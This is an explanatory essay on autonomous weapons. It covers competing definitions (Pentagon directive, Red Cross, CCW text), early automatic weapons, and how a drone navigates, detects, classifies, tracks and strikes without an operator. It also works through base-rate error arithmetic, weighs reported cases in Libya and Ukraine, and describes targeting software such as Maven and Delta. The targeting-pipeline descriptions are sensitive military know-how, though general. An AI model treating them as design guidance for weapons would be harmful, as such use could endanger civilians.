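# Autonomous Weapons and the Prospects for AI in War and Security over the Next Decade

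## What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Critics call these weapons "killer robots", though nearly all real examples are missiles, mines, ships' guns or small aircraft that fly one way. Militaries have had simple versions for well over a century. The subject has become urgent because cheap drones, small computers and artificial intelligence (AI) now allow weapons to pick out a far wider range of targets, including people, in cluttered places such as towns and treelines. Since 2014, governments have discussed how to respond under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties make decisions by consensus.

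The most cited definition comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sets American policy on these weapons. It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying the particular object, person or group to attack, and engaging it means using force against it. The definition does not depend on the weapon's shape, intelligence or ability to move.

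### Four weapons and the line between them

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, even if it can hold its altitude, follow a route and land by itself, because its pilot chooses the target and orders the attack. The pilot, who may be on another continent, makes these decisions while watching video from the aircraft.

Now suppose the pilot marks a truck on the screen and the drone's onboard software steers it over the last stretch, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Engineers call this terminal guidance. The directive classifies the drone as semi-autonomous because it attacks only targets a person has selected, though it can look autonomous because nobody controls it in its final seconds. The glossary lists terminal guidance among the jobs a semi-autonomous weapon may do for itself, as long as the operator decides which target to attack.

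A ship's automatic anti-missile gun, by contrast, counts as autonomous. The US Navy's Phalanx combines a fast-firing gun with its own radar. Once a sailor has switched it to automatic, it detects and tracks approaching objects and fires at those whose speed and course fit an incoming missile. The crew decided that anything matching that description should be shot down, but they did not pick the individual missile. Because they can stop the gun, the directive classes it as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon.

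The fourth weapon is a loitering munition, an expendable armed drone that waits over an area before striking. Israel's Harpy detects radar transmissions and dives on their source. It is also autonomous, because its crew chooses the area and the kind of signal, but the munition selects which radar to hit.

The U.S. Department of Defense says a person can select a group of targets, but the group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks rather than a type of tank. By that standard, the Harpy's crew did not select a target when they chose "enemy radars". The chair of the CCW's expert group took nearly the same position in September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, he told delegates that specifying a category of targets does not exclude a weapon from the definition if the system itself determines what to attack within that category.

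A weapon's category can depend on how it is used as well as on its hardware. Some homing missiles find their target only after launch. The directive treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets they selected. A radar-hunting missile could meet that test if aimed at one known site, but would not if sent to search a wide area for any radar that is transmitting.

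### Autonomy in functions and by degrees

Calling a whole machine autonomous is therefore a little misleading. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) recommend asking which of a weapon's functions run without a person. They use a military list of six steps in an attack: find, fix (establish the position), track, target, engage and assess. A weapon may perform one of these steps automatically while people do the rest. A simpler division is enough for the four weapons above.

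| Weapon | Moving | Finding | Choosing the target | Attacking | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Pilot, helped by an autopilot | Pilot, through cameras | Pilot | Pilot | Remotely operated |
| Drone that locks on to a chosen target | Pilot, then software | Pilot | Pilot | Software completes the attack | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's anti-missile gun in automatic mode | Fixed to the ship | Radar | Software, within set limits | Software | Autonomous, supervised |
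| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Software | Radio receiver | Software, among radars of a set kind | Software | Autonomous |

A weapon is autonomous if it chooses its own targets, whether or not it can move by itself. A ship's gun that selects its own targets qualifies even though it is fixed to the deck. A self-driving supply truck does not, because it isn't a weapon, even though its movement is fully automated.

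Each function can also be more or less autonomous. A gun that defends a ship for ten minutes against a few kinds of fast-moving object has much less latitude than a munition that searches a district for anything resembling a vehicle, though both choose their own targets. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomy as a spectrum and reports that the literature generally accepts this. Lundgren and Wood likewise prefer a sliding scale to a hard boundary between "automatic" and "autonomous", and cite a Red Cross finding that no clear technical distinction exists. They add that which task is automated matters as much as how much is automated. They worry much less about software that tracks a target a person has identified than about software that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person.

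Engineers call a machine autonomous if it carries out a task without anyone directing it at that moment. A weapon can be highly autonomous in this sense without having any autonomy in the philosophical sense, which is the capacity of a free agent to make choices and be responsible for them.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another common set of terms describes the human's position relative to a control loop. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each attack, on the loop when the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop when no person can intervene in time. The remotely piloted drone and the lock-on drone have a human in the loop, the ship's gun has one on the loop, and the Harpy's operator is out of the loop after launch.

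The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches these positions to the Pentagon's categories, but it treats supervised weapons as separate from lethal autonomous ones. The directive's own glossary counts supervised weapons as a type of autonomous weapon. The difference matters because, under the glossary's definition, a government can truthfully promise to keep a human on the loop and still field autonomous weapons.

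The middle position is also the least stable. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one its operator can halt before it does unacceptable damage, but that ability is less useful when time is short. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds, and if they cannot tell a real missile from a false radar track in that time, their supervision is only nominal. If a supervised drone loses its radio link, its operator can no longer intervene and goes from being on the loop to out of the loop.

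Even when humans are "out of the loop", someone has chosen the place, the time and the kind of target, and someone has launched the weapon. US policy builds on these earlier decisions by requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Governments and campaigners disagree mainly about whether such earlier decisions are enough.

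### Three definitions compared

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in almost the same way as the Pentagon. Lundgren and Wood group both definitions under what they call the standard view, in which a weapon is autonomous if it can perform the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets on its own. The operator may therefore not know precisely what the weapon will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish broadcaster Anews points out in a November 2026 explainer.

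Once a person lays and arms a landmine, it attacks whatever sets it off. Lundgren and Wood point out that it qualifies as an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross's functional definition. It does not qualify under American policy, but only because the directive explicitly excludes mines from its scope. Nothing in the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon would rule them out.

For years the CCW's members had no shared definition. In September 2026 the 128 parties agreed on one, which the chair called a working characterisation, as The Express Tribune reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). It resembles the American definition but also requires that a weapon be able to identify a target as well as select and engage it, and that it be capable of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life".

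The first addition, the word "identify", had a long history. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, describes it as one of the most debated issues of a week of negotiations. Each added verb is another condition, so a longer list can only narrow the class of weapons. The condition about loss of life is newer and did not appear in the main sentence of the expert group's December 2025 draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025).

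A drone that patrols by itself, finds enemy radio links and jams them is an autonomous weapon under the American directive, which covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force. On an ordinary reading of the CCW text, it is not a *lethal* autonomous weapon unless its jamming can kill. It is uncertain how much this condition excludes. Lundgren and Wood object that many systems built only to destroy objects can also kill people, for instance when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. The chair seems to confirm that reading in the United Nations transcript, where he says the text classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of what its makers designed it to do. The directive, by contrast, defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to do. This difference alone could lead governments to classify the same missile differently.

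Some governments have preferred much stricter definitions. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction". The same document said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, although Royal Navy ships carried Phalanx guns at the time. Lundgren and Wood think the definition served a political aim, and this seems right. Britain has since softened it. According to Hepworth and colleagues, China did something similar in 2018, when it publicly supported a ban but defined the banned weapons by criteria so implausible that hardly any weapon would have met them.

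The functional definition avoids this trick, because it covers weapons that exist and leaves open whether they are good or bad. But it includes landmines, missile defences and drones that hunt soldiers, so it is too broad to determine by itself what should be prohibited. Lundgren and Wood would keep a broad base definition and add specifications as needed, such as whether the weapon targets people or only objects, which functions run by themselves, and whether it keeps learning after deployment. That seems sensible, and diplomats who favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating others need similar distinctions.

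### Early automatic weapons

The oldest weapons that fit the definition contain no computer. Confederate forces laid contact mines on land and in rivers during the American Civil War. By 1939 Germany was laying sea mines that exploded when a ship's steel hull disturbed the magnetic field around them, a crude way of sensing a class of target. Neither kind of mine could distinguish military targets from civilian ones.

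Radar and electronics let weapons distinguish targets more finely. In the Vietnam War, American aircraft fired Shrike missiles, which homed in on radar transmissions. Navies worried that fast anti-ship missiles left sailors too little time to aim, so from the late 1970s they fitted automatic guns such as Phalanx, which entered service in 1980. Later in the 1980s, Israel Aerospace Industries developed the Harpy, which combined the radar-seeking missile with the ability to wait for a target to appear.

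These weapons worked because their targets, unlike a person with a rifle, had signatures that were easy to describe. A radar can be detected by its transmissions, and very little else over open water moves like an anti-ship missile.

### AI, narrow and general

A weapon can be autonomous without using AI. Definitions of AI vary, but the one from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, describes a machine-based system that "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A pressure mine infers nothing, and a gun that compares an object's measured speed with a fixed threshold hardly infers anything either. Both are still autonomous weapons, because the definition requires only that a weapon attack without further human approval.

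Software can use advanced AI to propose a list of targets from satellite images and intercepted messages, but it is not an autonomous weapon if people choose from the list and order the strikes. *Target Selection by Machines*, an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, distinguishes autonomous weapons, which select targets themselves, from tools that inform a human's choice.

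AI lets a weapon recognise targets that nobody can describe in a few measurements. Developers train a program on many example images until it can tell a tank from a tractor in most conditions. The program then identifies targets using patterns it has learned, which no engineer wrote down. This can make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict and explain, a concern that Anews attributes to the UN.

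All of this is narrow AI, which does one task or a limited family of tasks. A program that recognises tanks cannot plan a supply route or write a letter. General AI would be able to do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Definitions vary here too, and large language models have made the boundary less clear because they handle many kinds of text and computer code.

An autonomous weapon does not need general AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of tasks. A weapon is autonomous if no one has to approve what it attacks, so a sea mine from 1939 is fully autonomous despite having no general ability. A general AI that only drafts plans for a military staff is not an autonomous weapon, however capable it is. More capable AI could tempt commanders to hand over more of the steps in an attack, but someone would still have to connect the system to a weapon and remove the requirement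 for approval.

### The 2012 directive and the campaign for a ban

Academics were debating the ethics of such weapons by 2007, when the roboticist Noel Sharkey and the philosopher Robert Sparrow both wrote about them. Governments took up the question in 2012. On 19 November that year, Human Rights Watch published a report that called for a pre-emptive ban and popularised the distinction between humans in, on and out of the loop. Two days later Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre (2023), later of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, led the working group that drafted it.

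The directive lets the military develop and use autonomous weapons, subject to testing and, for some types, approval by senior officials. Journalists have often described it as a prohibition, but it has never been one, as the Congressional Research Service notes. A 2017 change only updated names and references, and the Pentagon made the first major revision in January 2023.

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a ban. The CCW's members first met on the subject in 2014. In November 2026 they gave their experts two more years to work on an instrument, but they have not yet decided its legal form.

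## How a weapon finds and strikes a target without an operator

The pilot of an ordinary armed drone sees the ground, steers and orders the attack over a single radio link. If the link breaks, most drones crash or drift off course. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls this "tether" the one critical weakness that today's unmanned systems share. Much of the autonomy now used in Ukraine was first developed to address it.

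### Why jamming makes autonomy attractive

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a drone uses. The drone's receiver can pick up the pilot's commands only while they are strong enough relative to that noise, and radio signals weaken quickly with distance. A drone closing on its target is therefore especially vulnerable, because it is far from its own pilot and near the enemy's jammers. It is also descending, which puts hills, trees and buildings in the way of the signal. Satellite navigation is even easier to jam because its signals come from orbit and are very faint when they reach the ground.

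Both armies in Ukraine have tried to protect the link between drone and operator. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army's research centre, draws on 38 interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and developers and with Australian officials and specialists. It reports that drone makers moved to new frequencies and to digital signals that hop between them, and that jamming crews struggled to cover the wider range. Some makers replaced the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone, and others added software that completes the attack if the signal fails. Russia has also turned to drones that relay the signal to one another, according to The Strategist's *The autonomous arms race in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

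Frequency-hopping radio signals, cables and relays all keep the pilot connected to the weapon. Software lets the weapon operate without that connection, at least for a while, but nobody can call it off while it is disconnected.

Jamming is a stronger argument for letting software choose targets at long range than near the front. Near the front, a pilot can often choose the target before the signal fails, so software that finishes the attack solves most of the problem. Molloy also reports that jamming there is still too thin to cover every frequency in use, so ordinary radio drones keep getting through. At long range, the pilot may never see the target. The drone then needs either fixed coordinates, which are useless against a truck that moves, or software that chooses the target. Manpower is another reason for autonomy. A Ukrainian developer who goes by "Walrus" says in Euromaidan Press'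 *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that autonomy would let one operator control several strikes at once.

### From launch to impact

A weapon with no operator has to navigate, detect objects, classify them, track one, decide to attack it and strike, all of which a pilot would otherwise do or supervise. Each step uses the result of the one before, so early mistakes carry through to later steps.

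A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing pictures from its camera with pictures of the ground stored before launch. It uses the comparison to estimate its position and then work out a heading. Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s, according to Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons. The method fails when the ground no longer resembles the stored picture. Snow can hide roads and field edges, and fighting may have destroyed the buildings that served as landmarks. An expert in *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, worries that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could develop an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

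Once the drone reaches its search area, its detection software picks out places in each camera frame where something stands out from the background, and usually marks them with boxes. Russian soldiers have posted footage with coloured boxes around buildings and vehicles, although tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju* cautions that the videos cannot yet be independently confirmed. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in combat trials, detection software often missed things a sharp-eyed pilot would have seen, even though its developers had trained it on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. Reliability drops quickly when a target is so far away that it is only a few pixels wide, according to a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard.

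To classify each object, the software takes the patch of image inside its box and returns a label with a score, such as "tank, 0.87". The score can be read as the chance that the label is right only if someone has tested the software against known answers in similar conditions. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that such a program compares camera images with examples loaded earlier and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does. It can therefore miss a target that looks unlike the examples or attack a decoy that resembles them. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone raid on Russian air bases, the Russians repainted aircraft and put tyres on them. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that this might prevent a drone from matching an aircraft to its stored image.

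A tracker then follows one object from frame to frame and predicts where it will be next. Smoke, trees or a bridge may hide the object for a few seconds, and the tracker has to find it again when the view clears. If two similar trucks are close together, the software may pick up the wrong one. A drone that locks on to a target needs the same kind of tracking whether a pilot or the drone itself chose the target.

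The decision to attack may be the simplest part of the software. Using limits set before launch, the program checks whether the object's label matches a permitted type of target, whether its score is above a threshold, and whether its position is inside the permitted area. If all three conditions are met, the weapon attacks. Raising the threshold makes the weapon attack fewer wrong objects but miss more real targets. Whoever sets the threshold makes this trade-off in advance, without seeing the scene.

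These checks cannot account for anything the label leaves out. Soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight still look like soldiers, but the law of war protects them. A person watching the video may notice raised hands or a dropped rifle. Software would have to recognise the gesture from a moving camera, perhaps seconds before impact, and treat the soldier as protected. Developers could train a program to spot the obvious signs, but a wounded man lying still can look much like a healthy man taking cover, and people also mistake one for the other.

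In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only ground robots and drones, and that the soldiers holding it had surrendered. The Decoder, a technology news site, added that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". Soldiers can surrender to a remotely operated machine because its operator can accept the surrender.

In the last step, the software turns the track into steering commands until the weapon hits something. At high closing speeds, small processing delays throw off the aim, and an obstacle beside the target may stop the attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video of the strike, which makes violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

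### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

Suppose a weapon searches an area that contains 1,000 objects, of which 10 are real targets. Its detector flags 95% of the real targets and 2% of everything else (these figures are invented). On average it flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real targets and 990 × 0.02 = 19.8 other objects, so about two-thirds of the 29.3 objects it flags are not targets.

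This happens because the other objects outnumber the targets by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false targets than there are real ones to find. In an area with the same 10 targets but only 40 other objects, the same weapon with the same software still flags 9.5 real targets but only 0.8 false ones, so about 92% of its choices are right.

| Scene | Real targets | Other objects | Real targets flagged | False targets flagged | Share of choices that are right |
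|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide area | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Small area | 10 | 40 | 9.5 | 0.8 | 92% |
| Small area after eight targets leave | 2 | 40 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 70% |
| Small area after all targets leave | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0.8 | 0% |

If *T* is the number of real targets, *N* the number of other objects, *d* the share of targets detected and *f* the share of other objects wrongly flagged, the share of correct choices is *dT* / (*dT* + *fN*). In the wide area, a detector that never missed a target would raise that share only from 32% to 34%. To reach 92% there with the original detection rate, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate, *f*, from 2% to about 0.08%, a 25-fold reduction. Sending the weapon to a place with fewer other objects per real target has the same effect.

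Drawing a smaller box on the map improves the share of correct choices only if the targets are known to be concentrated in that box. If they were spread evenly, a box with a twentieth of the objects would contain half a target on average, and the share of correct choices would still be 32%. Scouts, satellites or intercepted messages have to reveal where the targets are concentrated, and a commander has to act on that information before launch.

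That knowledge also goes out of date, so limits on time matter too. If eight of the ten targets drive away before the weapon arrives, the share of correct choices falls to 70%, and if all ten leave, anything the weapon flags is a mistake. If 500 civilian vehicles pass along a nearby road while the weapon circles, it will also wrongly flag about ten of them.

Real errors are less uniform than in this calculation. A detector with a 2% average error rate may almost never flag a house but often flag a tractor, so it could make far more errors than calculated in a farming district at harvest. Fog or snow may make every reading worse at once. The calculation also counts a correctly identified soldier as a success even if he is trying to surrender.

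### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine regularly use drones that lock on to a target a person has chosen. The evidence for this is strong because troops, manufacturers and outside analysts agree on it. Stepanenko says that Russian operators still have to choose the target, but their drones can increasingly pursue it afterwards. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, says that new Russian Geran and Molniya strike drones recognise targets and guide themselves in the final phase, and that Russia already uses them extensively.

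It is harder to say how much the technology improves accuracy. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says in The Strategist that AI detects roughly 70% of enemy hardware, in about 2.2 seconds per target. This is an official's figure for software that analyses battlefield video inside Delta, Ukraine's command system, and it measures detection rather than how often weapons hit their targets.

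Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that his firm's model identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In his demonstration on a computer, a percentage appeared above each vehicle and was lower for vehicles further away. The 80% figure appears to be the program's own confidence score rather than a measured rate of correct identifications, and Hipp has a commercial interest in promoting the product.

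Neither number is a hit rate. Measuring what terminal guidance adds would require comparing how often self-guiding and fully piloted drones hit similar targets under similar jamming. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes guidance modules for drones, says the industry needs standard benchmarks for battlefield performance. The Strategist says that many manufacturers rushed out AI targeting systems earlier in the war and that not all of them worked well. Until someone publishes a fair comparison, manufacturers' percentages are more useful as marketing than as evidence of how much the guidance helps.

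### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The first famous claim that a machine chose its own human targets came from Libya. In 2020 the UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove General Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli. The *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a UN report to the Security Council, named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, among the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" used against Haftar's retreating troops. It described these weapons as having "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

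The passage, reproduced in ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, is vaguer than the headlines about killer robots that followed it. It says that ordinary combat drones *or* autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 hunted down and "remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters, but it does not tie any particular attack to a Kargu-2. It also says that the weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link, but not whether they did so. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the report does not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone, while Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) reads it as implying that they probably did.

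Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports a denial from the manufacturer, STM, but The Independent cites STM's own description of a drone that uses machine learning to classify objects and to "select and engage" targets. Companies have reason to exaggerate autonomy to customers and to play it down when the UN is asking questions. The UN report is decent evidence that a weapon with an autonomous mode reached the battlefield, but poor evidence that it chose and killed a person there.

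### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 a report surfaced of a Ukrainian test two years earlier near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. According to Small Wars Journal, ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human input into the final decision. *Line Crossed?* (2026), an earlier article in the same journal that credits the story to *New Scientist*, says the quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers and had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, an order that makes no allowance for surrender.

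The claim is specific and plausible, but it rests on one named man, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He may well know what happened, but he also has an interest in showing what Ukrainian drones can do. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and no one watched the attacks through the drones' cameras. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, people inferred the deaths from later flights by piloted drones. Even if two bodies lay there, something else might have killed them.

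It also conflicts with official policy. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukraine bans its drones from targeting people fully autonomously in the final stage, though officials were discussing with companies how to relax the ban. Small Wars Journal describes a broader ban on any use of AI in the final stage of an interception. The narrower version seems more likely to be accurate, because the broader one would outlaw the terminal guidance that Ukrainian units use openly.

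Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has made a similar claim about occupied Crimea. He told *The Times* that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous AI system there, according to *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, a report by the Ukrainian news site Censor.NET. He said the system attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians. A former minister is a stronger source than a developer, especially when his account is hard to reconcile with his country's official position. He could know what his forces launched, but it is less clear how he could be sure that no civilian died in territory Russia controls.

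### The V2U and the attack on Zaporizhzhia

The Russian weapon most often discussed in this debate is the V2U, a small strike drone. Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of it in June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the service as saying that the drone's key feature is its ability to search for and select targets by itself using AI, and that Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine.

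Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* finds the claim that the V2U is autonomous technically credible. The drone carries a camera and a computer able to run recognition software, and it can navigate using images loaded before flight. But the article also expects "a lot of nuance" behind the claim. That caution is justified, because examining the hardware can show that a drone was capable of choosing a target, but not what its software did on a given day.

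Ukraine has recovered V2U drones, so Russia's use of them is well established. The claim that the V2U can choose targets is plausible but comes mainly from Ukrainian officials. Claims about particular victims have much less support. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that the drones injured people at a market, but it consists of automated summaries of press stories and adds no new evidence.

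The evidence that Russia uses autonomous drones became stronger in July 2026. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* reported Beskrestnov's finding that a Molniya drone with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian installation. He had previously seen that setup only on the V2U, which he believes Russia uses to train its recognition software.

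On 6 July a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. Kramer reported the strike in *The New York Times* the following month, in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. According to The Insider's summary of findings by Ukrainian officers and specialists, operators had sent the drone to that petrol station, and its software then chose what to hit. The specialists believe it was looking for propane tanks and could not steer around the building.

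Investigators found video cameras on the drones but no antennas for contact with an operator, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). The missing antennas prove little by themselves, because a drone can also fly a fixed route without one, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. An unencrypted computer module containing code and pictures of terrain was stronger evidence. Ukrainian specialists concluded from the code that its developers had trained the system to recognise and attack certain objects, including propane tanks. *New York Times* journalists saw two drones from earlier attacks that had failed to explode. Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed that the computer in a photograph was its product.

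This is the best documented of the cases because the evidence includes wreckage and code as well as testimony. Its weakness is that the people who interpreted the code work for or alongside one side in the war. Kateryna Bondar, a co-author of the CSIS analysis, made her comments conditional on the findings holding up. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, and *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) says it may be the first such Russian case. Both rely on the same newspaper investigation, so neither independently confirms its findings.

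Even if every finding is correct, whether the drone that killed three people counts as autonomous depends on the definition. Russia could argue that a person selected a discrete group of targets, the tanks at one named petrol station, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. The chair of the UN talks would probably call it autonomous, because its software determined what to attack within a category.

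### Has anyone fielded full autonomy?

CSIS gives conflicting answers on whether fully autonomous weapons have been fielded. It says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy that runs on the drone itself, and that Russia has come closest. Later in the same analysis, while urging the US military to experiment sooner, it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". Euromaidan Press concludes from more than a dozen interviews that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet, but quotes Walrus as saying that both sides already have the capability and do not use it widely.

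Much of this disagreement comes from differing definitions. CSIS means a machine that receives only a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellites, finds and identifies the target and chooses how to strike it. By that standard, the claim that nobody has fielded one seems right. Operators had to send the Zaporizhzhia drone to its petrol station, and it still hit a wall. By the functional definition, armed forces have fielded autonomous weapons for decades, including the Phalanx gun and the Harpy.

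Russia has probably used cheap drones in combat that rely on learned image recognition to choose among objects on land, where civilians may be nearby. Ukraine probably has too, if Fedorov and Kokhanovskyy are telling the truth. In both cases, the evidence fits testing better than regular deployment. Beskrestnov said in June 2026 that AI which selects a target and decides to attack was in the early stages of combat testing on both sides, and Censor.NET dates the Russian trials to between May and July that year.

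Such trials are a tiny part of the drone war. Ukraine used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, by Molloy's figures. According to CSIS, hitting a target with one first-person-view drone typically takes three to six people, including the commander who decides whether to attack.

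## Targeting software and the people who approve its choices

A commander still decides whether to attack in nearly all strikes, but software now does much of the work beforehand. Armed forces collect far more video, radio traffic and satellite imagery than their analysts can review. Targeting software combines this material and proposes and ranks targets, and a person approves or rejects each one. In CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Matt Mande and Gregory Allen report that American forces used such software to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That is far more than the total number of strikes attributed to AI drones that choose their own targets.

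Targeting software falls outside the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon when a person approves its choices, but it is hard to tell whether that approval is a real decision or a formality.

### From sensor data to a strike order

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), all US combatant commands now use it, and the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

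If a satellite photographs a missile launcher at the edge of a wood, Maven puts the picture on a map with other data about the same place, such as radar tracks, drone video and intercepted signals. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was feeding Maven data from 179 sources in 2024. Much of the time saved comes from merging these data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

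An image-recognition program then draws a yellow box around the launcher and labels it, and an analyst is supposed to confirm the label. Other proposed targets come from old records instead of new pictures. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy sites, each with a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carried reporting by *The Washington Post*.

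Maven can rank the proposed targets by importance. It also lists the aircraft and other weapons that can reach the launcher and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Stanley says that before Maven, people moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

The best-known measure of the gain comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) compares the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps with a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that many regard as the most efficient in American history. With Maven, the corps matched that cell using about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The comparison measures how many people a staff needs to process targets at a given pace, but not how often the targets were the right ones.

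Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, were added to Maven later. They let an analyst ask questions in ordinary English, search documents, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft possible courses of action. Palantir supplies them through a separate layer of software, which has used Anthropic's model Claude. An unnamed intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Nobody has published the measurements behind those figures. Language models also introduce a new kind of error, false statements in fluent summaries. An analyst can see from an image that the software has marked a tractor as a tank, but has to check the source documents to find a false statement in a summary.

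Ukraine's Delta began at the bottom of the chain of command, as a digital map that volunteers started in 2016 for soldiers in the Donbas, and it gained other functions one at a time. According to CSIS, it takes in data from drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors, electronic-warfare receivers and allied intelligence, and reports that civilians send through a chatbot. Units use it to keep their drones out of each other's way, tell friendly forces from enemy ones, exchange messages and watch live video in which AI picks out Russian equipment. Delta connects the around 400 types of drone that Ukraine flies. Maven began as a tool for intelligence and targeting and is less suited to directing thousands of drones at once. Russia is building its own equivalent of Delta, called Svod.

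### Whether the software is itself a weapon

*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, starts from the Pentagon's definition and argues that targeting software can be an autonomous weapon. Software can already merge sensor data, assign targets and determine what to strike and when, and Bondar and Mande expect it will soon do this without an operator in the loop. They would therefore classify "any agent" that selects and engages targets without further intervention as an autonomous weapon, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one.

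Suppose a drone flies to whatever coordinates it receives and explodes. If separate software picks the coordinates and sends them without human approval, no person has chosen the target. An official who examined only the drone would find no autonomy worth reviewing, because the selection happens in the software.

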